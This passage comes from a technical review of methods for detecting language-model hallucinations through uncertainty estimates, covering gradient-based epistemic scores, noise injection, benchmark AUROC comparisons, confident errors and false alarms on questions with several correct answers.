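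For answers with several tokens, Grünefeld and colleagues take the gradient of the average token probability. This gradient's squared norm includes products between the gradients of different tokens. Including these products is correct if one set of weights generates the whole answer, because changing a weight then affects all the tokens together.

### Can one ignore the shape of the posterior?

A real posterior would be narrow in some directions and wide in others. Grünefeld and colleagues replace it with isotropic noise, which is equal in size in all directions. They defend this partly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Measuring the posterior's true shape requires the training data, and measuring it on substitute text makes the model look too certain on topics that text covers and too uncertain on topics it lacks.

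They showed this with a small language model that they trained to sort newsgroup posts into 20 categories, so they could compute a reference score from all the training data. Scores that assumed equal noise ranked test posts much as the reference did, with a rank correlation of 0.979. Scores based on posts from a single subject area, such as science or computing, had correlations of 0.920 to 0.962. A representative sample from all the areas preserved the relative levels of uncertainty between subjects better than equal noise did, but an outsider can't know whether a sample is representative.

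They also argue that in large networks, methods that invert the curvature matrix end up with nearly equal noise in most directions. The training objective curves steeply in a few directions and is almost flat in the rest, so these methods add a small constant to the matrix to keep the flat directions from producing enormous variances. In most directions this constant is larger than the measured curvature. The usual penalty on large weights also corresponds to a prior that is equally wide in all directions, and the posterior stays close to that prior where the data constrain the weights little.

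This argument applies to most directions, but a prediction's variance depends on the directions in which its gradient points. If predictions rely mainly on the few directions that the training data constrain tightly, adding equal noise in every direction overstates the uncertainty in those few.

Grünefeld and colleagues also compared their score with careful simulations of the posterior in small networks. In classification, the rank correlations were between 0.44 and 0.99. As they enlarged a network from 12 weights to about a million, the correlation started at 0.97, fell as low as 0.66 and recovered to 0.87. In a second series, with networks of up to 67 million weights, the correlation stayed at 0.96 or above, but the reference was an approximation that treats all weights as independent, so it already included part of the assumption being tested. Language models are at least ten times larger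 than any of these networks.

The argument gives some support to noise injection, which also ignores the posterior's shape. But it supports adding equal noise to *all* the weights, whereas adding noise to the outputs of selected MLP blocks leaves out nearly every direction in which the weights could vary.

### Near-chance results on trivia

Grünefeld and colleagues then used the score to detect wrong answers by Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4. They tested it on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. They compared it with an aleatoric score, the average of p(1 − p) over the answer's tokens, and with existing methods. One of these is P(True), in which the model is prompted to say whether its answer is correct and the probability of "True" is the score. These are the average AUROC values, in per cent.

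| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 69 | 55 |
| Semantic entropy | 55 | 54 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 52 | 51 |
| Aleatoric | 60 | 60 |
| Epistemic (squared gradient norm) | 52 | 55 |
| Aleatoric and epistemic combined | 61 | 63 |

On TruthfulQA, adding the epistemic score to the aleatoric one raised the AUROC by 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.4. On TriviaQA, the gain was 0.6 points and could easily be zero. These are averages, and results differed widely between models. On TriviaQA, the epistemic score had an AUROC of 60 for Llama 2 but 42 for Phi-4, which is worse than chance.

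Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty may be less useful for detecting hallucinations than Liu and colleagues, among others, have assumed. Their explanation is that TriviaQA tests memory, and a model that has memorised a false version of a fact can assign it as much confidence as a true one. Its answer can then be wrong even when its weights aren't uncertain. TruthfulQA tests whether a model gives the truth or a popular falsehood, and small changes to the weights can alter how likely it is to give each.

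They didn't test noise injection, and their calculation could miss errors that it finds. The formula holds for small changes, whereas noise injection needs changes large enough to alter answers. On a third question, with a lead of 6 logits that noise shifts with a standard deviation of 3, the greedy answer would flip in 2.3% of draws, compared with 0.003% on question 1. Yet the third question's gradient score would be about 50 times lower, because at a lead of 6 the probability is so close to 1 that a small change hardly moves it. Noise would be most valuable for detecting confident errors of this kind.

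The gradient score also measures changes in the probability of one written answer, while answer entropy measures disagreement about the final answer. If noise moves probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", the gradient score rises even though both mean the same thing. In a long arithmetic solution, a slight change at an early step can lead to a different final number, but the average token probability of the original solution might barely change.

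The experimental setup is another reason for caution. Semantic entropy scored only 55 on TriviaQA in this setup, compared with 75.70 without noise in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The gap remains for nearly the same model. A compressed version of Llama-2-7B-chat scored 56 with semantic entropy here, while the ordinary version scored 74.03 with answer entropy in Liu and colleagues' experiments. If a standard detector does this poorly, the setup may also obscure other signals, perhaps because of the prompts or the way it labels answers. Still, P(True) reached 69 in the same setup, so the errors were at least partly detectable.

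Comparing actual noise with a gradient-based prediction of its effect would test the first two objections. When layers and tokens share one noise vector, as in Liu and colleagues' method, an answer's probability changes, to first order, by the dot product of that vector and the sum of the gradients at all the disturbed outputs. A single backward pass can therefore predict the effect of small noise. If actual noise detected errors much better than this prediction, the size of the noise or the change of answer would matter. If the two did equally well, the backward pass could replace ten generations.

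The two studies disagree less about trivia than their conclusions suggest, since noise injection also gained least on TriviaQA. Disturbing the weights probably adds little when the task is to recall a fact. Grünefeld and colleagues have no results on arithmetic, where noise injection gained most, so their conclusion about hallucinations in general goes beyond what they tested.

### Different benchmarks, different errors

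The kinds of error models make on each benchmark may help explain this pattern. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted errors into four groups by checking whether the model had the relevant knowledge and asking each question repeatedly.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned a false fact or a faulty method | 47.6% | 7.2% |
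| Knowledge deficit | The model hasn't learned enough to prefer the right answer | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| Context distraction | The model knows the answer, but something in the question favours another | 11.2% | 47.1% |
| Unstable inference | Several lines of reasoning are about equally likely | 2.4% | 20.0% |

Repeated sampling should work well on errors from unstable inference, and noise should help further if it changes which line of reasoning the model follows. Knowledge deficits also leave the candidate answers close in probability. Wrong knowledge is much harder to detect, because the model can repeat a false fact with confidence. Such errors make up nearly half of those on TriviaQA, so if noise rarely changes these answers, its benefit on that benchmark has to come from the other errors.

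This could explain the large gains on GSM8K instead of, or as well as, answer length. The percentages are rough, since Tong and colleagues used different checks on each benchmark and warn against strict comparisons. The link between unstable inference and repeated sampling is also partly circular, because repeated answers helped decide which errors were labelled unstable inference. The choice of dispersion measure can also matter more than the difference in errors. In Tong and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B, SelfCheckGPT scored 79.0 on GSM8K and 74.7 on TriviaQA, while semantic entropy scored 50.3 and 70.8.

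### Falsehoods learned in training

Adding noise can't reveal misconceptions that a model learned from its training text, and approximating the posterior over weights more accurately wouldn't help. For example, TruthfulQA includes a question about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and a popular false answer is that they grow in your stomach. Training on more text that repeats this answer would make the model more confident in it. If the text repeated the answer so often that every plausible setting of the weights led the model to give it, even the exact posterior would give that answer with certainty, and the epistemic uncertainty would be zero.

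Epistemic uncertainty can't reveal that the data are wrong. Semantic entropy fails on errors that every sample repeats, which *Semantic Energy* (2025) attributes to entropy comparing the model's possible answers only with each other.

Another language model, trained on different text, may have learned the right answer. *Uncovering Confident Failures* therefore measures how much more the answers of several similarly sized models differ from each other than one model's own answers do. This approach has an advantage over adding noise, which only produces variants of one trained model, but it still misses misconceptions common enough to appear in every model's training data. Detecting those requires comparing the answer with a reliable source.

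Training text usually contains the correction to a misconception as well as the misconception itself, so strong enough noise may sometimes bring out the correction. The small benefit of the epistemic score on TruthfulQA is consistent with this. But the same noise may also change correct answers that the training text supports no more strongly than it supports the misconception.

### Confident errors despite knowledge

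A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly all six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They then put each question in a slightly different setting. In one, the user writes like a child who needs help with a school project. In another, two students are preparing for a test, and the text has a few spelling mistakes.

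Some of the greedy answers became wrong. Simhi and colleagues counted these errors as certain if the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were certain, whether certainty was measured by the probability of the first answer token, its margin over the second most likely token, or semantic entropy. The percentages cover only errors on questions that the model had answered correctly before, so they don't give the share of all hallucinations that are certain.

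Chance alone does not explain these errors, because the certain errors in the child setting were often the same as those in the Alice and Bob setting. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the two sets overlapped by 27%, compared with 3.6% for random selections of errors. Gemma-2-27B was about as certain in its errors as the 9-billion-weight version, or slightly more so. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, increased certainty in errors. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

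When Simhi and colleagues used three uncertainty scores to decide which answers to withhold, the diversity of sampled answers let through the most errors. They didn't test noise injection, but we can use the flip example to estimate how much noise it would take to catch such errors. For a 50% chance that at least one of ten noisy greedy answers changes, each must have about a 6.7% chance of flipping. The noise must therefore shift the lead with a standard deviation of two thirds of the lead's size. An answer with a probability of 0.99 against a single rival leads by 4.6 logits, so the standard deviation would have to be about 3.1 logits. Noise that moved every lead this much would also overturn many correct answers. It could help only if wrong answers were much more sensitive to it than right answers with the same probability.

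Li and colleagues combined output uncertainty with answer stability to catch answers that a model gives confidently but without knowledge. The improvement over uncertainty scores alone was largest on datasets built to provoke hallucinations. This suggests that randomising the network's computation can expose some confident errors, but it doesn't show that this works for errors on questions the model can otherwise answer.

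Changing the question may work better for those. The errors in the two settings of Simhi and colleagues' experiment overlapped by only 30% to 50%, so asking again in the other setting would often have produced a different answer. Tong and colleagues change the question more selectively. In one of their examples, the model has to decide whether a musician is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The musician recorded for Warner Bros. Records but wasn't associated with the act All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model picks Clapton anyway, possibly because it associates the record label more strongly with him.

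The detector blanks out one phrase at a time and measures how the balance between the two candidates changes. It then removes an influential phrase and repeats the process. If the record label caused the error, removing it should let the remaining clue favour Stewart. A trained classifier turns these changes into a prediction. For Llama-3.1-8B, the detector did best on TriviaQA, the benchmark where noise helps least, with an AUROC of 94.9, compared with 74.7 on GSM8K.

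The theory behind the detector doesn't fully explain that result. Tong and colleagues label only 11.2% of TriviaQA errors as caused by distraction, so the classifier must also detect many errors of other kinds. The classifier also needs labelled answers for training and a plausible alternative answer for comparison, whereas noise injection needs labels only for tuning. Still, for short factual questions, blanking out phrases looks more promising than stronger noise.

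### False alarms on questions with several good answers

Detectors based on disagreement also flag correct answers. For example, a model asked to name one component of the fire triangle can correctly answer heat, fuel or oxygen. If it gave each answer about equally often, the entropy of its answers would be about 1.1 nats, and a rule that flags any disagreement among ten answers would flag this question almost every time.

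Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why ordinary benchmarks conceal this problem. They write p\* for the true distribution of answers to a question and p for the model's distribution, and divide the total uncertainty as follows:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

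Here the epistemic part is the model's actual distance from the truth, which differs from the disagreement between plausible models that noise injection is meant to estimate. If only one answer is correct, H(p\*) is zero and the epistemic part equals −ln p(correct answer). High entropy then guarantees a large error, because a distribution spread over many answers can't put much probability on the correct one. If several answers are correct, high entropy doesn't guarantee an error, because the true distribution may be just as spread out.

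Comparing noisy copies of a model can still raise a false alarm when a question has several good answers. Suppose a patient asks which drug to take for type 2 diabetes. One copy always answers metformin, another always answers sulfonylureas, and both are suitable drugs. The copies disagree completely, so nested sampling would classify all of the uncertainty as epistemic. Yet if the two answers are equally good, the pooled distribution matches the truth perfectly. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty prevents a false alarm only if each copy produces the full range of good answers by itself.

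To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues built two datasets of questions with several answers, MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553). They estimated p\* by counting how often each answer appears with the question's subject in Wikipedia. They checked how well different scores rank questions by the model's distance from p\*, using a statistic similar to AUROC. The table gives the range over six models, in per cent.

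| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 73 to 91 | 52 to 59 | 57 to 67 |
| Disagreement among three language models | 85 to 87 | 50 to 51 | 58 to 60 |

Uncertainty scores that work well when a question has one right answer become nearly useless when it has several. On the most ambiguous questions, many are even higher for models that are closer to the truth. *Entropy Is Not Enough*, a workshop paper on the same two-dataset approach, reaches the same conclusion.

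These figures don't directly measure how many hallucinations would be missed or falsely flagged. A model that always answers "heat" when asked to name one part of the fire triangle is never wrong, but Tomov and colleagues count it as having high epistemic uncertainty because its answer distribution is far from one that also includes fuel and oxygen. Their three models also come from different developers and may disagree more than noisy copies of one model would. However, the mathematical argument does apply to noisy copies. Tests on GSM8K, CSQA and TriviaQA can't reveal the problem because each question is supposed to have one correct answer.

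A different dispersion measure might reduce the false alarms. "Heat is one component" and "Fuel is one component" are different answers that don't contradict each other. Semantic entropy would put them in separate clusters, but a measure that counts only contradictions could accept both. No one appears to have tested such a measure with noise injection. Where possible, asking a question with a single answer is simpler, such as asking for all the components of the fire triangle instead of one.

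### Access to the network's activations

Noise injection requires permission to change a model's activations while it runs, not just to read them or the output probabilities. Customers who use a model through a company's interface can't add noise, but the company could add it and return a score with each answer.

A customer could instead add noise to an open-weight model and run the same questions through it. This would indicate which questions that model is uncertain about. Some of those will be hard for the closed model too, but the noise can't reveal where the closed model's knowledge is weak.
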